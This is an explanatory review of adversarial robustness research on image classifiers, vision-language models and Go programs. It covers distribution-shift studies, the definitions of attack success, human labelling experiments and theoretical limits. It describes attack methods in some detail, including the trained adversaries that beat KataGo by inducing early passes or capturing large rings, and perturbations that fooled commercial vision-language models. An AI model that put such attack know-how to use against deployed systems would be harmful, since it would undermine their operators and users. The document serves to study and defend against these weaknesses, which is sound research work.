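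### Does either kind of robustness carry over to new photographs?

ImageNet-C and PGD both alter existing photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* whether success on such tests predicts success on unaltered photographs from other sources. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The unaltered photographs came from test sets including ImageNetV2, collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes.

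A model that is better on the original test set will usually be better on a new one too, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from ordinary accuracy. They fitted a curve β to models without special robustness training, which predicts accuracy on the new test from accuracy on the original one. A model's effective robustness is how far it exceeds this prediction:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

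Here acc₁ is accuracy on the original test and acc₂ is accuracy on the new one. A method could raise ρ by lowering acc₁ without raising acc₂, so they also measured relative robustness, τ, the change in acc₂ when a method is applied to a given model. A useful method should make both ρ and τ positive.

Robustness to altered images barely predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among models with special training or extra data, the correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for PGD attacks, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. Ordinary accuracy predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly for standard models. Only training on much larger and more varied collections helped on several kinds of new photograph, and the best model reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 points to 7.5.

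Adversarial training did help on one natural test, which used nearby video frames. This test records a model's worst answer among frames that look alike to people, so it resembles an attack with a very small perturbation set. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. However, their average relative robustness was negative on both, at −8.5 and −0.7 points for one common network design. These models lost less accuracy than expected between frames, but they started from a lower level. On a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, one adversarially trained model did better on both measures, with 22.7 points of effective and 5.7 points of relative robustness.

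These results are consistent with Ford and colleagues' measurements. Taori and colleagues say that their data largely confirm earlier findings on altered images, such as the link between attacks and Gaussian noise. But the results are evidence against treating robustness as one general property of a model. The correlations average over many corruptions, and a few, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on new photographs better than others, but models trained on those corruptions did not gain substantial effective robustness on the new collections.

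Taori and colleagues also tested models on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that other researchers had selected because a ResNet-50 network misclassified them. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than guessing on it. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Photographs selected for one network's errors were much less difficult for better networks, so a fixed collection like this cannot substitute for an attacker who searches for errors in the current model.

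### How adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

Adversarial training sometimes makes a model less able to cope with new photographs. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets that differed in size, type of distance limit and budget. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant share of ordinary ImageNet accuracy across the models. On ObjectNet, the adversarially trained models kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy than ordinary models did.

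Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to spurious features, which help predict a label in the training data but do not determine it. Cows often stand on grass, for example, so grass helps a network recognize cows, but not a cow on a beach. ImageNet-C corrupts both the object and the background but keeps their usual pairings, while ObjectNet breaks many of them.

They used a linear model to show why training against attacks can encourage reliance on the background. If the object and the background carry the same signal during training, a model can put a weight of 1 on the object, or ½ on each, and predict equally well. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can move the score by up to ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is ε if all the weight is on the object and about 0.71ε if it is split equally. Using the background therefore makes the model harder to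 attack, but also more likely to fail when the background changes.

Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker can change both features by the full ε, so the score moves by ε with either set of weights and the background gives no extra protection. The background helps only if its signal has a larger scale than the object's, because the model can then give it a smaller weight. Moayeri and colleagues therefore expected background reliance to increase more consistently with L2 training than with L-infinity training.

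Their experiments supported this. One test compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. With random backgrounds, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and one trained against large L2 attacks lost 18.9%. The absolute loss was larger than for ordinary networks in nine of the ten L2-trained models but only five of the ten L-infinity-trained ones. Another test used land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of background was larger than for ordinary networks in all ten L2-trained models and six of the ten L-infinity-trained ones.

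The background tests are stronger evidence than the ObjectNet result because swapping backgrounds isolates the proposed cause more directly. Adversarially trained models have lower ordinary accuracy, and less accurate models may lose a larger share of their accuracy on ObjectNet regardless of how they were trained.

Moayeri and colleagues also tested the reverse effect by tinting CIFAR-10 images so that the colour helped predict the class. Networks trained on images with a more reliable tint were more accurate under attack, as long as the tints in the test images matched the classes in the same way. Ilyas and colleagues had traced adversarial examples to useful patterns that small perturbations can erase. A tint or a background can instead survive a small perturbation but stop being useful in a new setting.

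### Large models that read images

Evidence on large vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, is less complete. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes these models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain many corrupted images. Its experiments focus on noise, blur and snow, which still affect the models. Zhao and colleagues' deliberately chosen perturbations fooled leading commercial models in 60% to 97% of attempts. These studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. Researchers often study corruption and attacks separately, and *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a corruption benchmark, treats attacks as a distinct line of work.

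*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) makes a closer comparison by testing versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, with different image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers for the language model. Encoders trained adversarially at large scale withstood common corruptions better than earlier robust encoders, for every type and severity tested. This supports Ford and colleagues' view that the two kinds of robustness can improve together. The comparison is limited because its main measure is the percentage drop in performance from the mildest corruption to the most severe, and a model that already does badly on mildly corrupted images can still have a small drop.

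In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested several vision-language models, including versions of CLIP that had been hardened against attack. CLIP is a widely used model that matches images with text. The tests included ImageNet-A and pictures with misleading words written on them, and the hardened versions could be more vulnerable to such inputs than ordinary ones. Neither kind of input has to stay within a small pixel distance of an original image, so training against small perturbations doesn't directly protect against them.

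### KataGo and its trained opponents

Image classifiers still make errors on ordinary photographs, which leaves open whether a sufficiently capable system would also resist attack. Go is a good place to test this. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers first attacked it, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, so its opponent was trying to win in every training game. In theory, idealized versions of this training lead to a strategy no opponent can exploit.

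Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These adversaries could make only legal moves. During training they could feed any position to KataGo's network and read its output, but they could not see its parameters. They learned only from their own moves and used KataGo's network to predict its replies. They trained first against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as they began to win.

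The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, which means KataGo chose moves from its network alone. The adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computing that went into KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

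The researchers repeated the attack on the protected version and got a different exploit. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate may not drop until one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected version without search. Search, measured in visits per move, improves KataGo's play by examining possible continuations. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3% of games against the original version and 95.7% against the protected one. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it won 72% of 50 games.

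The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. No single ranking of strength can predict all three results. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents had not revealed this weakness. Go players had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before.

Once someone has found the attack, it can be used without access to KataGo's network. A Go expert on the team learned it from game records and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. The trained adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against.

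KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. The existing adversary soon lost all 50 games against an updated version using only 32 visits per move. After further training against the updated networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different form of the attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They attacked later versions of KataGo that had received more training on ring positions. They also trained a defender and an adversary against each other for nine rounds, and built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network. The results in the table come from both papers, except the 27% figure, which comes from the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

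| Program attacked | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% |
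| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Final adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Separately trained ring | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Separately trained ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new attack on the December 2023 version, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. The vision transformer result shows that the weakness does not come only from convolutional networks, which other leading Go programs use to process the board in small patches. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions that expose a shared mistake.

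The defences made attacks harder. The defender with nine rounds of training lost 81% of games to one adversary at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096, so more search protected it against that opponent. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, the research organization behind much of the Go work, also accepts that greater capability often improves robustness. But the final adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, after using about a quarter of the computing that went into training the defender.

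Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender against them. The final defender lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had already met, but it remained vulnerable to new versions of the ring attack, which human players find no harder to answer than the old ones. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks, which would require ways to find them with less computing, or updating the defender while an attacker is still learning to beat it.

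## Which inputs count as errors: three definitions and tests with people

The rules of Go determine who wins, so nobody disputes that KataGo lost its games against the adversaries, but there are no such rules for labeling an altered photograph. If an attacker changes a picture of a horse until a network labels it "dog", the network has made an error only if the picture still shows a horse. In most experiments, researchers assume that it does and keep the original label.

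Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions of a successful attack in the research literature. Each requires the model's output on the altered input, h(x′), to differ from something else:

- **Prediction change**, h(x′) ≠ h(x): the output differs from the model's own output on the original.
- **Corrupted instance**, h(x′) ≠ c(x): the output differs from the correct label of the original.
- **Error region**, h(x′) ≠ c(x′): the output differs from the correct label of the altered input.

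Szegedy and colleagues used the prediction-change definition. Mądry and colleagues used the corrupted-instance definition, as does RobustBench when it measures accuracy under attack. The earlier formula for worst-case risk uses the error-region definition.

The three definitions agree if two assumptions hold. Initial correctness means that the model labels the original input correctly, so h(x) = c(x). Truth proximity means that no permitted change alters the correct label, so c(x′) = c(x). Truth proximity alone makes the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree, but the prediction-change definition matches them only if initial correctness also holds.

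### A worked example

Suppose a lender should approve an application if the applicant has a job (x1) and identification (x2). The true rule is "x1 and x2", but the model has learned "x1 and x2 and x3", where x3 means that the applicant owns a car. An output of 1 means approval.

| Change | Correct answer | Model's output | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
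| (0,1,1) to (1,1,1) | 0, then 1 | 0, then 1 | Attack | Attack | Correct answer |
| (0,1,0) to (1,1,0) | 0, then 1 | 0, then 0 | No attack | No attack | Error |
| (1,1,0) to (1,1,1) | 1, then 1 | 0, then 1 | Attack | No attack | Correct answer |

When an applicant with identification and a car gets a job, the model correctly switches to approval, but this counts as a successful attack under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. When an applicant without a car gets a job, the model wrongly keeps refusing, and this error counts only under the error-region definition. In the last row, an applicant whom the model had wrongly refused buys a car, and the model now gives the right answer. This counts as an attack under the prediction-change definition.

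The definitions can give the same overall score even when they disagree about which applications are vulnerable. If all eight combinations are equally likely and an attacker may change one entry, worst-case risk is 50% under every definition. But only two of the four applications that are vulnerable under the error-region definition are also vulnerable under the others.

In all three rows, the applicant's circumstances really change. If someone without a job only claims to have one, the form reads (1,1,1), but the application should still be refused. The corrupted-instance definition suits this case because the classifier must find the correct label of the original from a corrupted copy.

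### The case for the error-region definition

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees a wrong answer on the altered input. It also sensibly assigns zero worst-case risk, at any budget, to a model that has learned "x1 and x2" exactly, since such a model never makes an error. Under the other two definitions, an attacker needs only 1.25 changes on average to succeed against the same model, because its output changes whenever the correct answer does.

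The definitions can also give very different results for a model that does well on ordinary tests. Diochnos and colleagues tested a simple learning algorithm on inputs with 100 yes-or-no entries, where an input was positive if certain entries were all "yes". The algorithm starts by requiring all 100 entries to be "yes" and drops any entry that is "no" in a positive training example. If the true rule requires 20 entries, only about one random input in a million is positive. The 7,232 training examples almost never include one, so the model keeps requiring all 100 entries. It is still wrong on fewer than one random input in 10,000.

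An attacker needs to alter about 50 input bits on average to change this model's output, so the model looks very robust under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. It is only about a fifth as robust under the error-region definition, because altering about ten bits is enough to make the input satisfy the true rule, and the model then wrongly outputs "no".

The main objection to error-region risk is that it is usually impossible to measure because altered inputs have no labels, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. A test set has a label for each original input, but an attack can produce millions of altered versions that nobody has checked. Wang, Webb and Rainforth therefore use the corrupted-instance definition. They reject prediction change as a measure of overall robustness because a network that always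 gives the same wrong answer would get a perfect score.

Diochnos and colleagues accept that the other definitions could serve as estimates when the true label of the altered input is unavailable, but they want to keep the estimate separate from the definition. For image classifiers, the estimate's accuracy depends on the assumption that a change within the pixel limit never alters the correct label. Researchers can test this assumption by asking people what the altered images show.

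### Human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images

Bartoldson and colleagues ran such a test on the 2,629 images, out of 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set, that fooled their best model under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each image, choosing among the ten classes and marking their confidence as low or high. They then labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can read images, also labelled the attacked versions.

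The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions. GPT-4 got 44% right. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model had classified correctly. This assumption gives an average human accuracy of 90.46%, which was rounded to 90% earlier.

They also counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid, which is 7.3% of the test set and somewhat less than the "roughly 10%" in their summary. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the judges gave the same wrong label as the model. One attacked image of a horse looks like a dog to people.

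The study was small, and all three participants worked on the project. They did not label the 7,371 images that the model got right, so the estimate of 90% is too high if people would misread some of those. But they also made mistakes on the clean versions, so the attack did not cause all their errors. The attack targeted the network, so the results do not show how people would do against images designed to fool them.

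The study implies that truth proximity fails on some CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation limit of 8/255. If an attack makes a horse look like a dog, a network that labels the image "dog" agrees with people, but RobustBench counts that label as an error. A model that labeled every image as people do therefore could not score 100%. Still, the invalid images account for only about a quarter of the model's errors. Excluding them raises its accuracy to 79.49% and the estimated accuracy of people to 96.46%.

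The number of invalid images also depends on which network the attacker used to make them. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gaziv and colleagues in which attack images fooled people more easily if the network under attack had first been made robust. A pixel limit that preserves the correct label in attacks on an ordinary network can therefore fail to preserve it in attacks on a robust one. The problem may also affect training. In one example, the weaker attack used in adversarial training changed an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, which the network would still have to learn to call a horse.

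### Changes that alter the true label but not the output

A network can also fail by keeping its old answer when the correct one has changed, as when the lender's model still rejects an applicant who has found a job. An invariance attack exploits this failure. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the idea and showed that the class-specific content of an image can change almost arbitrarily without changing a network's internal activations.

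Two later papers looked for such changes within the range that defended networks are supposed to withstand: *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). Both used MNIST, the only image dataset on which networks could already resist large changes.

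Their attack does not need a network. For each digit, a program searches the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moves each pixel value of the original as close to the match as the limit allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit gave it the same new label.

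| L-infinity limit (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Made by | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Another version of the attack limited the number of pixels changed, known as the L0 distance. Successful changes altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Tramèr and colleagues report that 55 of 100 digits got a new label, 34 kept the old one and 18 produced no agreement, which adds up to 107. For the same experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues give 48 instead of 55 in their text. That makes the total 100, so 48 is probably the right figure for the 70% threshold. They also give 14 instead of 21 for the program's changes at 0.3.

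One network had a certificate, a 2019 proof by Zhang and colleagues that its accuracy on the MNIST test set was at least 87% under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within this limit, the network's output matched the original label 96% of the time but matched the people's label only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched the people's label 12% of the time. The proof is correct, and the network largely kept its answers as guaranteed, but people read most of the handmade digits as different numbers. The certificate covers corrupted-instance errors, so a network can satisfy it while giving answers that people consider wrong.

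A network can become this insensitive if, for example, it first turns every pixel fully black or fully white, depending on which side of mid-grey it falls. Small changes to the nearly black-and-white MNIST digits then rarely affect the output. But Jacobsen and colleagues constructed pairs of images that people read as different digits and that become identical after this step, so the network has to give both the same label.

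#### Does training against attacks make this worse?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that defences against ordinary attacks make networks more vulnerable to invariance attacks. On the digits whose label had changed under the L0 attack, an undefended network matched people's labels 80% of the time, and the defended networks matched them between 27% and 58% of the time. But the size of this gap depends on which undefended network is used. The one in Jacobsen and colleagues' earlier paper matched people's labels only 54% of the time, slightly less often than two of the defended networks did. On the L-infinity digits, that network never matched people's labels, so it did no better than the defended ones.

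A second experiment is better evidence because it varied only the budget used in adversarial training. Networks trained against larger changes agreed with people less often on the altered digits. Even training with a budget below 0.1 made a network more vulnerable than an undefended one. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem, but networks trained this way against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

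Tramèr and colleagues also argue that no single limit on the size of changes works for an image if some harmless change is larger than the smallest change that alters the correct label. If the limit is below that smallest change, a network may still fail on the larger harmless one, but if the limit is above it, a network that gives the same answer for every change within the limit must be wrong at least once. In one photograph from Jacobsen and colleagues, a change with an L2 size of 23.2 removed a tennis ball, while a change of 24.3 was nearly invisible.

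Replacing L2 with a better distance does not easily solve this. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance that always places images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels would be as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, anyone could classify a new image by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

The experiments on MNIST imply that limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are too large for some digits. They may suit others, since Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other. Their program always changed a 1 into a 7 or a 4, for example. It is less clear how much invariance attacks matter for photographs, because no network resists changes this large to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and some defences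 for that collection aim to resist 32/255. A network that resisted every change up to 32/255 would have to ignore some changes that people see.

### Attack images that influence people

In the MNIST experiments, researchers changed what the images showed. Other experiments left the pictured object unchanged and tested whether perturbations computed to fool networks also affect people. This requires a standard of correctness other than the viewer's own answer, because a person judged by their own answer could never be wrong. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues used the label that people give the clean image and assumed that the perturbation was too small to change it.

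The researchers computed perturbations that fooled ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is enough to notice. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering random patterns, and then chose between two classes such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, some pictures had the same perturbation flipped upside down, which adds a similar amount of visual noise but does not line up with the picture.

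Elsayed and colleagues found that the perturbations influenced people's choices. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues give figures for an experiment with the same design and number of participants in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) with the real perturbations than with the upside-down ones.

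This does not prove that the pictures looked to people like the class the networks assigned. With only two options, a person who finds a cat harder to recognize will choose "dog" more often, even if the picture does not look like a dog. The perturbation might also cover important parts of the animal. Veerabadran and colleagues found some support for this when they gave people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, as the error rate was 13.5% with the real perturbations and 8.9% with the controls.

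Researchers had already disagreed about whether people and networks classify attack images in the same way. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people images ranging from television static to photographs and found that they could reliably anticipate the machine's label. Dujmović and colleagues argued in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement was weak and varied greatly from person to person and from image to image. They attributed it to people making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour and choosing from a short list of possible answers. When they controlled for these factors, agreement fell almost to chance.

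Veerabadran and colleagues designed three further experiments to avoid these problems, with nearly 400 people in each. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The perturbations ranged from 2 to 16 steps. In one experiment, the photograph did not show the given class, and one version had a perturbation towards that class while the other had the same perturbation flipped from left to right. In another, the two versions had perturbations towards different classes, such as "elephant" and "clock", so participants could not tell which one looked more like a clock just by noticing which was less clear.

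In all three experiments, people chose the networks' favoured version more often than chance, by about 3 to 7 percentage points on average, and the advantage grew with perturbation size. This is good evidence that small perturbations carry some information that people can use. But participants had to choose between two versions of the same picture, so they could not decide by recognising the original object. The result does not mean that they mistook an elephant for a clock, as a network might.

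A pixel limit therefore cannot be justified by saying that changes within it mean nothing to people. The size of the limit alone also does not determine whether people will still give the original label. People with unlimited time still told cats from dogs correctly 86.5% of the time when perturbations of 32/255 were computed on ordinary networks. Members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team correctly labelled only about 64% of the much smaller CIFAR-10 images that had fooled a robust network, although the perturbations computed on that network were only 8/255. The two tasks also differ in other ways, such as the number of possible answers, but a limit meant to preserve the correct label has to be checked for the particular images, attack and viewing conditions.

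## What theorems prove about all classifiers and certificates about one

Experiments test one model at a time, so they can't show whether a better design would resist attack. Several theorems limit how robust any classifier can be on a given kind of data, however the classifier is trained. A certificate instead proves that one particular model keeps its answer under every permitted change to one particular input.

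### Random bit strings are always close to an error

Diochnos and colleagues proved a limit for inputs that are strings of n random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The attacker may flip bits, and distance is the number of bits flipped. Under the error-region definition, which they use, an attack succeeds only if the classifier's answer is wrong for the altered string.

The theorem depends on concentration of measure. In a long random string of n bits, the number of 1s is nearly always close to n/2. With 10,000 bits, the average is 5,000 and the standard deviation is √n/2, or 50, so 98% of strings have between about 4,884 and 5,116 ones.

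Suppose a classifier is wrong only on strings with at most 4,883 ones, which make up 1% of all strings. A typical string has 5,000 ones, so an attacker can turn it into an error by flipping 117 of them to 0. About 99% of strings have at most 5,116 ones and so need at most 233 flips. An attacker who can make about 117 flips therefore raises the risk from 1% to 50%, and one who can make about 234 raises it to 99%.

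The classifier cannot escape by making its errors elsewhere. A version of the isoperimetric inequality for bit strings implies that no other error set of the same size is harder to reach than this one. For large n, an attacker can raise the risk from μ to μ′ with about

r ≈ √n · (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)) / 2

flips, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from 1%, this gives about 1.17√n flips to reach 50% and 2.34√n to reach 99%. Diochnos and colleagues also prove slightly weaker bounds, 1.52√n and 3.04√n, that hold for every n.

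The share of the input that an attacker must change shrinks as inputs get longer, from 1.2% of the bits in a 10,000-bit string to 0.12% in a million-bit string. As with Gaussian noise, a much lower error rate gives little protection. For the 10,000-bit string, cutting the initial error rate from 1% to one in a million raises the number of flips needed to reach a 50% error rate from 117 to about 238.

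*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to many other kinds of data, including points on a high-dimensional sphere, Gaussian data and any input made of n independent parts. These spaces are concentrated, which means that most points lie close to any set that holds at least half of the probability. An error set with a small but fixed probability therefore cannot be far from half of the points, because too few points lie that far away to make up the error set. So at least half of all points are close to an error, and most of the remaining points are close to one of those. In each case, the change an attacker needs grows only with √n, although the constants are worse than for random bits.

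### Why the theorems do not settle the matter for images

Photographs differ from random bits in that neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Diochnos and colleagues say that their results do not cover images, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether image data are concentrated. Data in well-separated clusters are not concentrated. If all pictures of cats lay in one tight cluster and all pictures of dogs in another far away, a classifier could misclassify some cat pictures while every dog picture stayed far from any error.

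The limits could still carry over to images if a smooth enough function turned Gaussian noise into realistic pictures. A small change to the noise would then produce only a small change to the picture, so noise close to an error would produce a picture close to an error.

The changes the theorem permits may also be large enough to alter what a picture shows. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so 1.17√n is about 33. In the tests with people described earlier, the changes that made people read a digit differently altered only about 26 pixels on average. So even if digits behaved like random bits, the theorem would not guarantee an error on an image that still looked like the original digit.

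Finally, the theorem applies only to classifiers with some initial error, so it sets no limit on one that is always right. It also proves only that errors exist nearby, and finding them could take more computing power than an attacker has.

### A task on which accuracy and robustness conflict

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple task on which no method can avoid this drop. Each input has a label of +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of η times the label and standard deviation 1.

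With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label only slightly better than chance. But the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, but this is far too little to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1. A classifier that relies on that mean falls from 99.9% accuracy to about 0.1%, while one that uses only the strong feature stays at 95%.

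Tsipras and colleagues proved that a cleverer combination of features cannot do well on both measures. If p is the reliability of the strong feature, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier that gets at least 99% of clean inputs right therefore gets at most 19% right under attack, and one with at least 96% clean accuracy gets at most 76%.

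These numbers follow from the 5% of inputs on which the strong feature is misleading. A classifier with 1% error must get at least four-fifths of them right, so it has to rely on the weak features over the strong one. The attacker reverses the weak features of the other 95% of inputs, which makes them look exactly like the misleading ones. The classifier again relies on the weak features, so it gets at most one-fifth of them right, or 19% of all inputs. More training data cannot help, because the theorem applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

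The result depends on treating the original label as correct after the input is altered. An altered input is indistinguishable from an ordinary input with the opposite label, so even an ideal observer who saw only the altered version would usually mislabel it. The construction therefore describes an attacker who can erase most of the real evidence about the label, and it applies less clearly to perturbations that leave a picture unambiguous.

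Some evidence suggests a similar conflict among real networks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to attack. According to its fitted curve, the L-infinity distance needed for an attack falls by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that accuracy causes the weakness.

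### Robust learning can need more data

Even when a robust classifier exists, learning it may take far more examples than learning an accurate one. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes of points scattered around opposite centres, θ and −θ, in d dimensions. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate is of order d^(1/4).

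A single labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier with an error rate of at most 1% on clean inputs. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough to reach the same error rate. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any algorithm's expected error under attack is close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

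The extra data are needed because weights learned from one example are mostly noise. On a clean input, the effects of the noisy weights largely cancel. But when an attacker pushes every coordinate against its weight, the effects of all the weights, noisy or accurate, add up in the attacker's favor. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so the attacker's gain falls below the real signal only when n is of order ε²√d. The proof that fewer examples are not enough uses a single fixed perturbation for each class, so the limit holds even against an attacker who never looks at the classifier.

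The need for data also depends on the type of input. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second task in which every coordinate is either −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to −1 or +1 removes any perturbation smaller than 1 and needs no extra data. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step to an ordinary network made it almost as robust as the best published models against changes of 0.1. (This is the same step that can make a network ignore changes that people read as a different digit.)

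CIFAR-10 was much harder. An adversarially trained network resisted attacks on almost all of its training images but on only 47% of test images. Without attacks, it labelled about 87% of test images correctly. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the dataset might be too small to train a standard network robustly. The later gains from synthetic images fit this explanation.

### Is the trade-off inherent in images?

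In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack conflict however much data a learner has. If a lack of data causes the loss of clean accuracy instead, more data should reduce it. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, adding synthetic images raised both kinds of accuracy, so a shortage of data accounted for much of the loss in that case. It may not account for all of it, because the best defended models still make many more errors on clean images than the best ordinary ones.

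The conflict between accuracy and robustness is avoidable for some data. Suppose that any two images from different classes are more than twice the attacker's budget apart. An altered image is then always closer to its own original than to any image of another class. A rule that gives it the class of the nearest possible original would be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. No such rule exists in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where inputs with opposite labels overlap. Even for separated data, this argument proves only that a good classifier exists, and training a network on a limited sample may not produce it.

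People often cite human vision as proof that vision can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks are more accurate than humans on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile patterns that humans ignore.

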